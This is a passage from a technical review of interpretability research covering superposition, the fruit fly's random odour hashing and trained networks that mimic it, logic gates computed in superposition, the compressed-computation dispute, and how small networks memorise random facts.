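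They then measured the output matrices of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and scaled its row to length 1. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, but they didn't fit a line because the data were noisy. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred a similar exponent, −0.88, from the published Chinchilla scaling results.

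These exponents fit the explanation but don't rule out others. Wider models in these families are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues must assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. For language models, they report how the average overlap varies with width, but they don't compare the spread of overlaps with that of random vectors, the comparison that revealed order in their toy models.

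### The fly's sense of smell

Each receptor neuron in a fruit fly's antenna carries one of about 50 types of odour receptor. Neurons with the same receptor type converge on one spot in the brain, called a glomerulus. From there, projection neurons carry the signal to about 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six projection neurons, apparently selected at random. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5 percent of Kenyon cells, and the hundred or so that stay active form a tag for the odour.

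Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, identified the fly's odour tagging as a variant of locality-sensitive hashing. Similar odours get similar tags, so a fly that has learned to avoid one odour will also avoid others like it. Two unrelated tags of 100 cells out of 2,000 would share only about five cells by chance. The usual hashing method reduces the number of dimensions with a dense random matrix. The fly's circuit increases it instead, connects each output to only a few inputs, and keeps just the strongest outputs. Dasgupta and colleagues report that these changes can also improve similarity search on computers. They tested them on 10,000 items from each of four datasets of images and word vectors (*Supplementary Materials*, 2017).

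Engineers have since copied the scheme. *A Drosophila-inspired intelligent olfactory biomimetic sensing system for gas recognition* describes a gas detector that expands 16 sensor readings to 640 numbers with a sparse random matrix, then sets the 32 largest to 1 and the rest to 0. In these algorithms, as in HashedNets, the designer supplies the random part.

Several theories try to explain why unstructured wiring might help an animal. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* proposes that it lets the animal learn from small, arbitrarily chosen groups of Kenyon cells. Other models treat smell as compressed sensing, and *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* points out that they also call for unstructured connections. However, newer maps of the fly's synapses show some bias in which inputs connect to the same Kenyon cell, so the fly's wiring is only approximately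 random.

### Networks trained to classify odours

In *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested whether gradient descent would produce this wiring if it wasn't built in. Their network had 500 receptor neurons, 50 projection neurons, 2,500 Kenyon cells and 100 outputs, one for each class of odour. Each odour was a list of 50 receptor activations, each a random number between 0 and 1. They drew 200 odours as prototypes, assigned two to each class, and gave every other odour the class of its nearest prototype. They trained the network on a million odours.

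All weights up to the Kenyon cells had to be zero or positive, like excitatory synapses. At the start, every projection neuron connected to every Kenyon cell, with random weights between 0.02 and 0.08. Whenever one of these weights fell below 0.02, the training program permanently set it to zero.

The trained network classified about 75 percent of new odours correctly, against about 1 percent for guessing. Receptor neurons of the same type had converged on the same projection neuron, as they do in the fly's glomeruli. Kenyon cells kept an average of three to seven of their 50 inputs, depending on the training settings, compared with about six in a map of an adult fly's brain. Sparse connections also appeared without the pruning rule. A recurrent version had no fixed layers, and each of its 2,500 neurons started out connected to all the others. After training, about 50 neurons acted as projection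 neurons, and most of the rest took five to ten inputs from them. This version's accuracy was 67 percent.

In MIT's *Artificial networks learn to smell like the brain*, Guangyu Robert Yang, who led the study, said of the number of inputs per neuron, "Biology finds six, and our network finds about six as well." The match is weaker for mice. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 25 to 200 receptor types and extrapolated to the mouse's 1,000 or so. The extrapolation predicted about 106 inputs per neuron when the odour classes were fixed, but only about seven when the network had to keep learning new classes. Experiments on mice suggest 40 to 100. Wang and colleagues also excluded networks with no clear gap between strong and weak connections, because they could not reliably count the inputs.

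Locusts solve a similar problem with much denser wiring. *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System* (Rajagopalan and Assisi, 2020) reports that each Kenyon cell in a locust receives input from about half of the projection neurons, compared with about 5 percent in the fly, which has roughly three projection neurons for each of the 50 types. In the paper's computer model, the Kenyon cells could separate similar odours with either density of wiring. So telling odours apart doesn't by itself require limiting each Kenyon cell to about six inputs.

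The trained network also lacks the step in the fly's hashing scheme that keeps only the most active 5 percent of Kenyon cells, so it resembles locality-sensitive hashing mainly in its wiring. Its Kenyon cells are ordinary ReLU neurons. When Wang and colleagues added an inhibitory neuron modelled on the fly's, the accuracy and the glomeruli hardly changed, and the number of inputs per Kenyon cell rose moderately.

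### Testing whether the wiring is random

Wang and colleagues compared the trained connections with shuffled ones. They randomly permuted the projection neurons across all the connections, keeping the number of inputs to each Kenyon cell the same. At every stage of training, the average similarity between the input weights of two Kenyon cells was about the same in the trained and shuffled networks.

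The average similarity is a weak test for patterns in the connections. If every surviving connection has the same strength and every Kenyon cell has six inputs, the average depends only on how many Kenyon cells each projection neuron feeds. Shuffling the connections doesn't change those totals, so the average would stay the same even if the shuffle had destroyed a strong pattern.

They also used a better test, checking whether pairs of glomeruli shared Kenyon cells more or less often than in the shuffled wiring. If each of 2,500 cells takes six inputs at random, a given pair should share about 31 cells, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Preferred pairings would increase this spread across pairs, and a balanced design would reduce it. Wang and colleagues found no discernible structure. *Evolving the Olfactory System*, an earlier workshop version of the study by Yang, Wang and Sun (2019), called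 the connections "sparse and random", while the 2021 paper usually calls them "unstructured". The later word is safer because failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that the connections are random.

### Learned or left over from the start

Weights that look random after training may have kept the randomness they started with. If the loss doesn't favour one arrangement over another, gradient descent can leave the original pattern largely in place. Random-looking weights therefore aren't enough to show that a network has learned a random projection.

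One control is to train from several sets of starting weights. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, rotating all the columns of W together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the loss can't determine a pentagon's orientation. The orientation depends on the starting weights, and the researchers rotated their solutions into alignment before comparing them. The shape must come from training, since five random directions almost never form a pentagon.

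Another control is to make the same measurement on an untrained layer. The average overlap in the language models would not distinguish a trained layer from an untrained one. If the rows of an untrained output matrix consist of independent random numbers centred on zero, their average squared overlap is already 1/m. Liu and colleagues' result for toy models is stronger evidence of learning, because the spread of the overlaps was mostly lower than for random vectors.

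In the odour network, training must have produced the sparsity, because every Kenyon cell began with all 50 inputs. The initial weight vectors of two Kenyon cells had an average cosine similarity of about 0.89, while two cells with six equally weighted inputs chosen at random would average only 0.12. Training thus made the Kenyon cells much less alike. The number of inputs each cell kept also depended on the task, which would be hard to explain if the starting weights had set it.

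Wang and colleagues also found that training could remove randomness from these networks. The connections from receptor neurons to projection neurons also began dense and random, but training organised them into glomeruli. In another experiment, the network had to report an odour's class and whether it was attractive, aversive or neutral. Ten of the 50 receptor types signalled attractive or aversive odours. The layer that had held only Kenyon cells now split into two groups. One group had around 2,000 neurons, each with five to seven apparently random inputs, and dealt mainly with class. The other had 50 to 200 neurons, typically with a single strong input each, and dealt mainly with attraction and aversion. Silencing either group badly impaired performance on its own task but had little effect on the other task. Training therefore produced specific connections when the task rewarded them,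 even in a layer that otherwise looked random.

The order in the glomeruli depended on the task and on the constraint that weights from receptor neurons to projection neurons could not be negative. When Wang and colleagues removed this constraint, each projection neuron mixed many receptor types in a dense pattern. The patterns were largely uncorrelated, so the layer looked random, but accuracy stayed the same.

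It is less clear whether training selects which six inputs a Kenyon cell keeps. All 50 receptor types have the same statistics in the odour task, so small differences between the starting weights could decide which connections survive. One could test whether the surviving connections started out stronger than the others. Choosing carefully may also gain little, because there are about 15.9 million ways to choose six inputs from 50, so 2,500 random choices will seldom include the same set twice.

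The most direct control is to freeze one layer's weights and train only the others. The hashing algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues is an extreme case because its projection is never trained, and it shows that random connections are good enough for similarity search. For the odour network, freezing the original dense weights would be a poor comparison because the Kenyon cells would all respond in much the same way. It would be fairer to give each Kenyon cell six random inputs, freeze those weights and train the rest. If accuracy stayed near 75 percent, training would have contributed the number of inputs per cell but not the choice of inputs.

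When Wang and colleagues imposed stereotyped patterns on the connections to the Kenyon cells, accuracy fell substantially. A balanced design that spread the pairings evenly could still match or beat random wiring. In the much smaller network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, balanced codes with low overlaps did clearly better than random ones. Starting the odour network from a balanced design would show whether training preserves the order or scrambles it.

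## Logic gates in too few neurons: random designs against trained circuits

Overlapping codes let a layer represent more items than it has neurons. They may also let it compute more functions than it has neurons, which is harder because every function needs a non-linear step and only the neurons provide one.

The standard test case is universal AND, as *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls it. The input is m bits, of which at most s are on. For every pair of bits, the network has to output 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. With 100 bits there are 4,950 pairs.

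A single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), computes the AND of two binary inputs. A layer with one such neuron for each pair of m inputs, or m(m−1)/2 neurons in total, therefore computes every pairwise AND without error. A much smaller layer has to rely on few inputs being on. If three of 100 inputs are on, only three of the 4,950 pairs have an AND of 1, so a neuron shared by many pairs seldom receives more than one such pair at a time.

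Hänni and colleagues count a pair as computed if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, plus a constant, is within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. A threshold that merely separates the two answers would be an easier requirement, but the gap between them could then be too small for the next layer to use.

### The random design

The network that Hänni and colleagues propose needs no training.

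1. Connect each input to each neuron with probability p. Connections have weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or 0 if none are on.
2. To read out a pair, find the neurons that happen to have connections from both inputs. In a layer of d neurons there are about dp² of them.
3. Average their outputs.

If only the two inputs are on, each of these neurons outputs 1, so their average is 1. If only one input is on, the neurons all output 0. Errors come from other active inputs that reach the same neurons, and they can only raise the average, much as a Bloom filter's only errors are false positives.

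To illustrate how large the errors are, suppose there are 1,000 inputs, three of them on, and 10,000 neurons, with p = 0.05. Each neuron reads about 50 inputs, and each of the 499,500 pairs of inputs shares about 25 neurons. If both inputs of a pair are on, each shared neuron has a 5 percent chance of also reading the third active input, so the average output of the shared neurons is about 1.05 instead of 1. If only one is on, the average is about 0.10 instead of 0, because a shared neuron may also read the other two active inputs. If neither is on, a shared neuron responds only when it reads at least two of the three active inputs, and the average is about 0.007.

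Averaging over 25 neurons limits the scatter around the 0.10 error to about 0.06, but only a smaller p reduces the error itself. A smaller p leaves fewer neurons that read both inputs. With four times as many neurons, though, we can halve p and still have 25 that read both inputs of each pair. This halves the error to 0.05, so the error falls as 1/√d.

Some pairs also share far fewer neurons than average. When the average is 25, a few of the 499,500 pairs share six or fewer. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log² m/√d, which gives the average pair log⁴ m shared neurons and makes such low counts very unlikely. The width needed for an error below ε is then 1/ε² times a power of log m, even though the number of pairs grows as m².

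This result applies to very large m. For 100 inputs and 4,950 neurons, the formula (with natural logarithms) gives p = 0.30, so each neuron would connect to about 30 inputs and the outputs would be noisy. The same number of neurons could compute every pair exactly, with one neuron for each pair.

The width has to grow faster if the inputs are themselves in superposition. For this case, the paper's abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons, while the theorem gives about √m, both ignoring powers of log m.

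Hänni and colleagues also prove that an ordinary untrained layer can do the task with normally distributed random weights and zero biases. The readout for a pair of inputs adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only one input is on, the two groups cancel on average. If both are on, the two weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the difference is positive. The required width is again about 1/ε². A network could therefore do well on this task even if training hardly changed its first layer.

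### How few neurons are enough

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study the limits of this compression. Their network must compute m′ chosen pairs, with its inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition so that one layer can feed the next. They assume that at most two inputs are on.

The construction uses on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters, has a fixed number of layers, and makes no errors. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the network size by about v2^v log m, so the method is practical only for very sparse inputs.

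Adler and Shavit's design gives each AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both of that AND's inputs to the whole set. Every neuron in the set computes the same AND, and averaging and thresholding then remove most of the leakage from overlapping sets. In the design of Hänni and colleagues, each input has a random set instead, and the network computes an AND in the neurons that two inputs' sets share. Output channels work best for inputs that appear in at most m′^(1/4) of the ANDs. For inputs that appear in more, Adler and Shavit use reusable input codes, and they need a third method for ANDs that combine one input of each kind.

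The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose one architecture can compute any ordered list of m′ pairs, depending on its weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold enough bits to tell all the lists apart. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 pairs, there are roughly 499,500^1000 lists, so the weights must hold about 18,900 bits. A single square matrix of eight-bit weights would need at least 49 rows and 49 columns to hold that many.

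In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. For square matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, this requires at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, so the construction is within a factor of √log m′ of the best possible. The bound doesn't depend on the activation function, and it still holds if the network gets a fixed share of the inputs wrong. It is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n of these functions, although it could store exponentially many features.

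The width of the first design of Hänni and colleagues grows only as a power of log m. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the design's readout has a separate row of weights for each pair. The matrices therefore aren't square, so the bound on parameters still applies but the bound on neurons doesn't follow from it.

### Do trained networks use these designs?

For some tasks, training seems to produce the codes that output channels require. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas, such as an OR of several ANDs, and looked only at whether each weight was positive, negative or near zero. Inputs to the same AND tended to have matching codes across the neurons. They report that these matches were much more common than chance would produce and formed gradually during training,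 and that accuracy broke down when the formula had too many terms for the codes to fit.

Even on a small task of this kind, training can find a different solution from the designed one. In *Computation in Superposition*, Rick and Kyle trained six neurons to recognise eight valid pairs of first and last names. They had designed a solution in which each neuron detects four of the pairs and three neurons have to agree. A couple of the trained neurons worked that way. Others used a trick they hadn't foreseen, which gives each first name an arbitrary score and its matching last name the opposite score. Only valid pairs add up to zero, so two neurons, ReLU(sum) and ReLU(−sum), are enough to reject every wrong pair. The trick depends on each name belonging to only one valid pair.

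Universal AND differs from both tasks because every input takes part in many ANDs. With 100 inputs, each belongs to 99 of the 4,950 pairs, far above the about eight at which Adler and Shavit stop using output channels. The random design with one code per input is the obvious candidate for this task.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on this task and found a different circuit. His standard network had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. Its linear readout had one output for each ordered pair of inputs, and so ten million weights, which meant that only the number of neurons was tightly limited. Nearly all pairs have both inputs off, so Newgas weighted the loss to make the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active inputs count equally. He also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

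The input weights of each trained neuron took only two values, about +0.1 and −0.25. Roughly three-quarters were positive, with no visible pattern in which inputs had which value. The weights in the random design also take two values, but most of them are zero. In Newgas's circuit, every neuron receives every input and contributes to every output.

For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. The table gives their outputs for a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other 98 inputs.

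| Class | Weights for the two inputs | Share of neurons | Neither on | First on | Second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +, + | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | +, − | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | −, + | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −, − | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A, B₁, B₂ and C stand for the average output of each class, then 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 in the other three cases. Newgas found that the trained readout weights closely matched this combination. Other combinations of the same four averages give any other function of two bits. For example, exclusive or is (20/3)(B₁ + B₂) − (40/3)C. The same hidden layer therefore works for all of these gates, and the readout determines which one the network computes.

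The other active inputs add noise. In the sparse design they can only raise a neuron's total. In the dense circuit the positive and negative weights nearly cancel on average, and the readout can average over hundreds of neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of each answer is of order s²/d, so halving the typical error takes four times as many neurons, about the same trade-off as in the random design. For the sparse design he estimates a variance of order s/(√d log² m). The dense circuit is therefore less noisy when s grows more slowly than √d/log² m.

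That comparison rests on approximations that Newgas says he hasn't proved, and it drops all constants. For his standard network, √d/log² m is about 1.5, less than the three active inputs, so the formula alone can't explain why training produced the dense circuit at this size. Weight decay, which Newgas also mentions, may matter as much. It penalises squared weights, so spreading a computation over many small weights incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it in a few large ones.

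The same dense circuit appeared at almost every width, with more noise in narrower networks but no sudden failure. Even networks with enough neurons to assign a separate one to each pair, which would have eliminated errors, learned this circuit.

More active inputs did change the solution. With about ten or more, and mainly in networks with no more neurons than inputs, the output for a pair was sometimes 0.4 times the number of its inputs that were on. A network would produce this output if it scaled that number instead of computing the AND, because 0.4 is the slope that minimises the squared error when the three cases (zero, one or two inputs on) count equally. In other runs, the first layer stayed at its starting values and only the readout changed.

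Newgas also froze the first layer, a control missing from the odour network study, leaving the input weights of 10,000 neurons at their random starting values. The trained readout followed a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. He suggests that any sufficiently random mixture of sparse bits may allow a linear readout of logical functions, with some error. This reading fits the theorem about untrained layers and implies that training improved a random code that already worked.

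### The compressed-computation dispute

Newgas took the term "compressed computation" from a toy model that Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model had 50 ReLU neurons and a residual connection, and was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A network that computes the ReLU for only 50 of the inputs, one per neuron, has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained model reached about 0.06 and treated all the inputs alike. It seemed to be computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, though Braun and colleagues suspected that this might be subtly different from computation in superposition.

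*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Jai, Sara and colleagues, June 2025) traced the improvement to a quirk of the training target. The model embedded the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions and read the outputs along the same directions. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection leaked a little of each input into the outputs for the others. To reach the target, the neurons had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M corrects this leakage.

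Jai and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx and varied M. A random symmetric M almost reproduced the original result. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution that ignores half the inputs. For small M, the loss fell almost in proportion to the size of M's entries, which suggests that the gain came from fitting M. The weights support this explanation too, because the directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues.

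Braun and colleagues had a different explanation, that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. To test this, Jai and colleagues trained a network with M present and then continued training it with M removed. If the network had learned to compute 100 ReLUs, it should have kept its advantage. Instead, the loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple solution. This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, although Jai and colleagues haven't fully worked out how the network uses M.

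The reply led to a better experiment. Lucius Bushnaq, one of Braun's co-authors, suggested in a comment that the loss should change, as *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* acknowledges. Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, who had co-written the original paper and supervised the critique, followed up on this suggestion in the 2026 experiment that produced the balanced codes of five to seven neurons.

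Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so M could no longer account for any gain. The network shared its neurons only after they also replaced the squared error with a fourth-power loss. The simple solution's loss was then about 28 times the trained network's, and a random network's about 56 times. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also produced sharing. When they put the random embedding back, the network learned the same kind of code, so the embedding wasn't responsible this time. They describe the result as an apparent example of the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues, but the match is only suggestive, because the theory covers logical ANDs and the trained network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs.

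Linda and Phil argued in July 2026 that squared error does not favor superposition. For example, suppose that one of three features is active, with value 1, and a linear network must pass it through two neurons. The network can represent two features perfectly and drop the third, which gives an average total squared error of 1/3. It can also place all three at the corners of a triangle. With the best scaling, the active feature's output is then 2/3 and the other two are −1/3, so the total squared error is again 1/3. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead of squared, dropping a feature still gives an average total of 1/3, but the triangle gives only 1/27.

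Linda and Phil's proof covers only some cases and assumes a linear readout. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues formed superposition under squared error, but they had a ReLU after the readout. Newgas's networks also shared neurons under a root-mean-square loss, though the weighting of rare cases and the weight decay may have favoured sharing.

The advantage that codes trained on a fourth-power loss have over random ones may shrink as networks grow. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares trained and random codes with twice as many features as neurons. Its measure is roughly the number of features that can be active at once while a linear threshold is still guaranteed to detect them all. With 50 neurons, this limit was 4.5 for trained codes and 3.2 for random ones, a gain of 42 percent. With 400 neurons, it was 10.5 against 8.9, a gain of 18 percent. All the networks were trained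 for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may simply have needed more.

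## How small networks store random facts

A network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs can apply one rule to all of them. If each pair of tokens instead has a random label, no rule predicts the labels, so the network can only memorise individual facts such as (token 17, token 402) → label 9.

Programmers often store such a table as a hash table, which puts each value at an address computed by hashing its key. The address doesn't depend on the value, so changing a fact changes only one slot. A network could work similarly if its early weights gave every token pair a random-looking code that didn't depend on the facts, and its later weights mapped the codes to labels.

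### Hash and lookup in a language model

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, in *Fact Finding* (December 2023). They studied how the model completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for about 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. They traced the lookup to five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, which receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The output of these layers gives the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of names.

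A sum is an awkward input for a lookup. For any linear function f,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four names. If a neuron reads the sum directly and fires for both real basketball players, it must also fire for at least one of the two mixed names.

The team first tested a simpler explanation, in which a single neuron recognises a person's full name and then outputs everything the model has stored about them. The evidence was against it. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers made the model's answers worse, so the layers were not working separately. Each of nine facts about Michael Jordan depended on mostly different neurons. In the neurons that acted most directly on the answer, typically only about 23 percent of the response to a particular combination of names arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came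 from earlier layers.

The alternative was "hash and lookup". The first of the five layers would scramble the summed names into codes that barely overlap, and the later ones would map those codes to sports. In the strong form of this hypothesis, the hashing layers would treat all names alike, whether or not the model had facts about them. Google DeepMind published mixed results in the third post of the series:

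- Linear classifiers trained on the activations should do no better than chance until the lookup begins. In fact their accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although there was a marked increase between layers 4 and 5.
- The MLP outputs were larger for known names than for unknown ones, which a pure hash wouldn't produce.
- The layers did break the linear structure of the sum. Most MLP outputs were 60 to 70 percent of the way to losing it completely, while the residual stream went from about 30 percent after layer 2 to 50 percent after layer 6.
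- One neuron in layer 5 behaved like part of a lookup. It responded more strongly to baseball players, and fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284.

The team concluded that the strong form was false but that a weaker form might be partly true. The weaker form is very hard to refute because in it the early layers already carry some information about the sport. Even if a network started with a perfect hash, a few steps of gradient descent would probably make the codes of known names more distinct.

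Nanda and colleagues also tried a toy model that mapped pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, and found it no easier to interpret. They recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying its outputs, because they doubted that the table's internal mechanism had much more structure to find.

### The 2026 challenge

In July 2026 Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq returned to this kind of toy problem. They challenged readers to write down a network's weights without gradient descent, so that it stores as many random facts as a trained network of the same size.

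They began with a one-layer transformer and trained versions with different parts removed. Adding an MLP let a network learn 60 to 373 percent more facts, a larger effect than any other part had. Attention turned out to be unnecessary, because networks that simply added a vector for each token did as well or better. The challenge therefore uses a very small architecture. For a first token a and a second token b,

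logits = U · ReLU(E₁[a] + E₂[b])

Here E₁[a] lists the weights from the first token, a, to each neuron, E₂[b] lists the weights from the second token, b, and U maps the neurons to labels. The network has no biases, and its answer is the label with the highest logit.

The challenge also requires fewer neurons than input tokens, because the task has an easy solution without that limit. With one neuron for each possible first token and one extra, the first token can switch off every neuron but its own. The second token then sets that neuron's activation, h, to the number of the correct label, counting from 1. If the extra neuron is always on, the output weights can give label n a logit of 2nh − n², which is highest at n = h. For h = 4, labels 3, 4 and 5 get logits of 15, 16 and 15. This network stores every possible pair without error, much like an ordinary array. Linsefors and Bushnaq doubt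 that training would find it, since only two neurons are active for any fact.

### Labels as sets of silent neurons

With fewer neurons, labels have to share them. Linsefors and Bushnaq build their weights in three steps.

1. Give each label its own set of neurons. Spread the labels evenly over the neurons and keep the overlaps between sets small.
2. For each neuron, list all the facts whose labels use it. The neuron must be silent on every one of them. Give a weight of −1 to the first tokens that appear most often in the list, and do the same for the second tokens. If a fact in the list still has no token with weight −1, give both its tokens weight 0. All other tokens get +1.
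3. Connect each label's logit to its own neurons with weight −2, and to all other neurons with weight 0.

Each fact in a neuron's list then has either a token with weight −1, which cancels any +1 from the other token, or two tokens with weight 0. The neuron's total input on these facts is never positive, so it outputs 0. The right label's logit is therefore exactly 0, and a wrong label's logit is negative unless all its neurons also output 0.

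ReLU turns every negative input into exactly 0, so a weighted sum can show whether all of a label's neurons are silent. If the right label's neurons were active instead, they could have any positive value, and a wrong label with a few very active neurons could get a higher score. Gibson's network also tests whether all positions match, but it uses active positions and makes them equal by clamping them.

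An example needs only four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 are assigned to label A, 2 and 3 to B, 3 and 4 to C, and 4 and 1 to D. The first token is p, q or r, and the second is x, y or z. The five facts are px → A, qy → A, py → B, qx → D and rz → C.

Neuron 1 belongs to A and D, so it must be silent on px, qy and qx. The tokens q and x each appear twice in this list and get −1. Every fact in the list contains at least one of them, so the other tokens get +1. The same procedure for neuron 2 gives −1 to p and y and +1 to the rest. Neuron 3 belongs to B and C, so it must be silent on py and rz. No token repeats, so p, y, r and z get 0, while q and x get +1. For neuron 4, the tokens q, x, r and z get 0, while p and y get +1.

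| Input | Neurons 1 to 4 | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| px | 0, 0, 1, 1 | **0** | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| qy | 0, 0, 1, 1 | **0** | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| py | 2, 0, 0, 2 | −4 | **0** | −4 | −8 |
| qx | 0, 2, 2, 0 | −4 | −8 | −4 | **0** |
| rz | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −8 | −4 | **0** | −4 |

All five answers are correct. The first four facts show why a label needs more than one neuron. Label A is right for px and qy but wrong for py and qx, which together contain the same four tokens. A neuron that is inactive on both px and qy can't be active on both py and qx, for the same reason that the basketball neuron had to fire for a mixed name. So neuron 1 rules out A for py, and neuron 2 rules it out for qx.

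Adding a sixth fact, rx → C, causes two errors. Neurons 3 and 4 now need different weights, and after the update D ties with the correct label on both px and rx. With the same codes, raising two weights from 1 to 2 (from r to neuron 1 and from p to neuron 4) breaks both ties and leaves the other answers correct. Limiting the weights to three values therefore reduces capacity even in this tiny network.

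### How many facts fit

Linsefors and Bushnaq searched for the largest number of facts that each kind of network could store at a range of sizes. At 90 percent accuracy, this capacity grew as the model dimension to the power 1.97 for trained networks and 1.93 for hand-coded ones. The number of parameters grows as the square of the dimension, so both kinds store a roughly constant number of facts per parameter. But trained networks store about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded ones. When only the input weights are hand-coded and gradient descent trains the output weights, the ratio falls to about 3.5.

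At 100 percent accuracy, the partly trained networks still store about 3.5 times fewer facts. The fully hand-coded ones store about 27 times fewer at one of the sizes tested, and the gap widens as the networks grow. The hand-coded scheme allows occasional ties, and a single tie brings accuracy below 100 percent.

The similar growth rates reveal little about the algorithm, because they follow from counting bits, as Adler and Shavit did for logic gates. With L equally likely labels, storing F random facts takes F log₂ L bits, or nearly 100,000 bits for 10,000 facts and 1,000 labels. Any method that uses a constant share of the bits in its weights will store facts in proportion to its parameters, apart from the logarithm. The constant factor and the weights themselves reveal more about the algorithm.

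Linsefors and Bushnaq also tested a network close to a hash table. They set its input weights at random, froze them, and trained only the output weights, so the code for a token pair couldn't depend on the facts. This network stored significantly fewer facts than one with hand-coded input weights and trained output weights, which stored far fewer than a fully trained network. So at these sizes, adapting the input weights to the facts greatly increases capacity, and a hash function doesn't do this. The random network's capacity grew somewhat faster than the square of the dimension, so its disadvantage may shrink in larger networks.

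### Comparing the weights

The trained weights partly resemble the hand-coded ones. When Linsefors and Bushnaq trained a network on only as many facts as the hand-coded version could hold, its input weights formed a narrow cluster at zero and a broader one on each side. The hand-coded weights are −1, 0 and 1. In a network trained on as many facts as it could hold, the weights were much more spread out, perhaps because the three clusters had merged.

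The output weights match less well. The hand-coded ones take two values, −2 and 0, while the trained ones have large positive and negative peaks and a small peak at zero. Trained networks also seem to store facts as patterns of active neurons, the reverse of the hand-coded scheme. So the three clusters could come from a different method that also needs positive, negative and absent connections. Linsefors and Bushnaq present these as surface-level observations and report no interventions on the neurons.

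### Two bits per parameter

Newgas, who blogs as Boris the Brave, had measured capacity on an even simpler task in April 2025. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes a network that receives two tokens, each with m possible values, and must output the corresponding bit from a random m × m table. The network adds the two token embeddings and passes the sum through one MLP. With fixed random embeddings, the loss reached zero once there were about m²/2 parameters. A 100 × 100 table holds 10,000 random bits, so about 5,000 parameters would be enough, or about two bits per parameter.

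Newgas's best hand-made construction stored 1.58 bits per parameter. The trained networks stored about 27 percent more, a much smaller gap than in the 2026 challenge. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because he used two possible outputs, gave every token pair a label and trained on the whole table.

He describes the network as adding up simple tables. If each token has its own set of weights, neuron i outputs

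h_i = ReLU(W_ia + W′_ib + c_i)

where W_ia and W′_ib are the contributions of tokens a and b, and c_i is a bias. With weights of 0 or 1 and a bias of −1, the neuron outputs 1 on a chosen set of rows and columns and 0 elsewhere. Take the table

1 1 1
0 1 0
1 0 1

One neuron can cover the four corners, where the row and column are each 1 or 3. Another can cover rows 1 and 2 of column 2. The sum of their outputs is the complete table.

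The trained networks apply the same principle less neatly, with real-valued weights and neurons that subtract as well as add. Newgas found the solution spread over nearly all the neurons, and he couldn't explain how it reaches two bits per parameter. In this picture, each neuron changes many entries of the table at once, and the answer for each address depends on many neurons.

### Associative memories

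Another way to store facts without training is to treat a weight matrix as an associative memory. Suppose that fact i links a key vector k_i to a value vector v_i. The memory is the matrix W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ, which adds up one simple matrix for each fact. Multiplying it by a key gives

W k_i = v_i (k_i·k_i) + Σ v_t (k_t·k_i)

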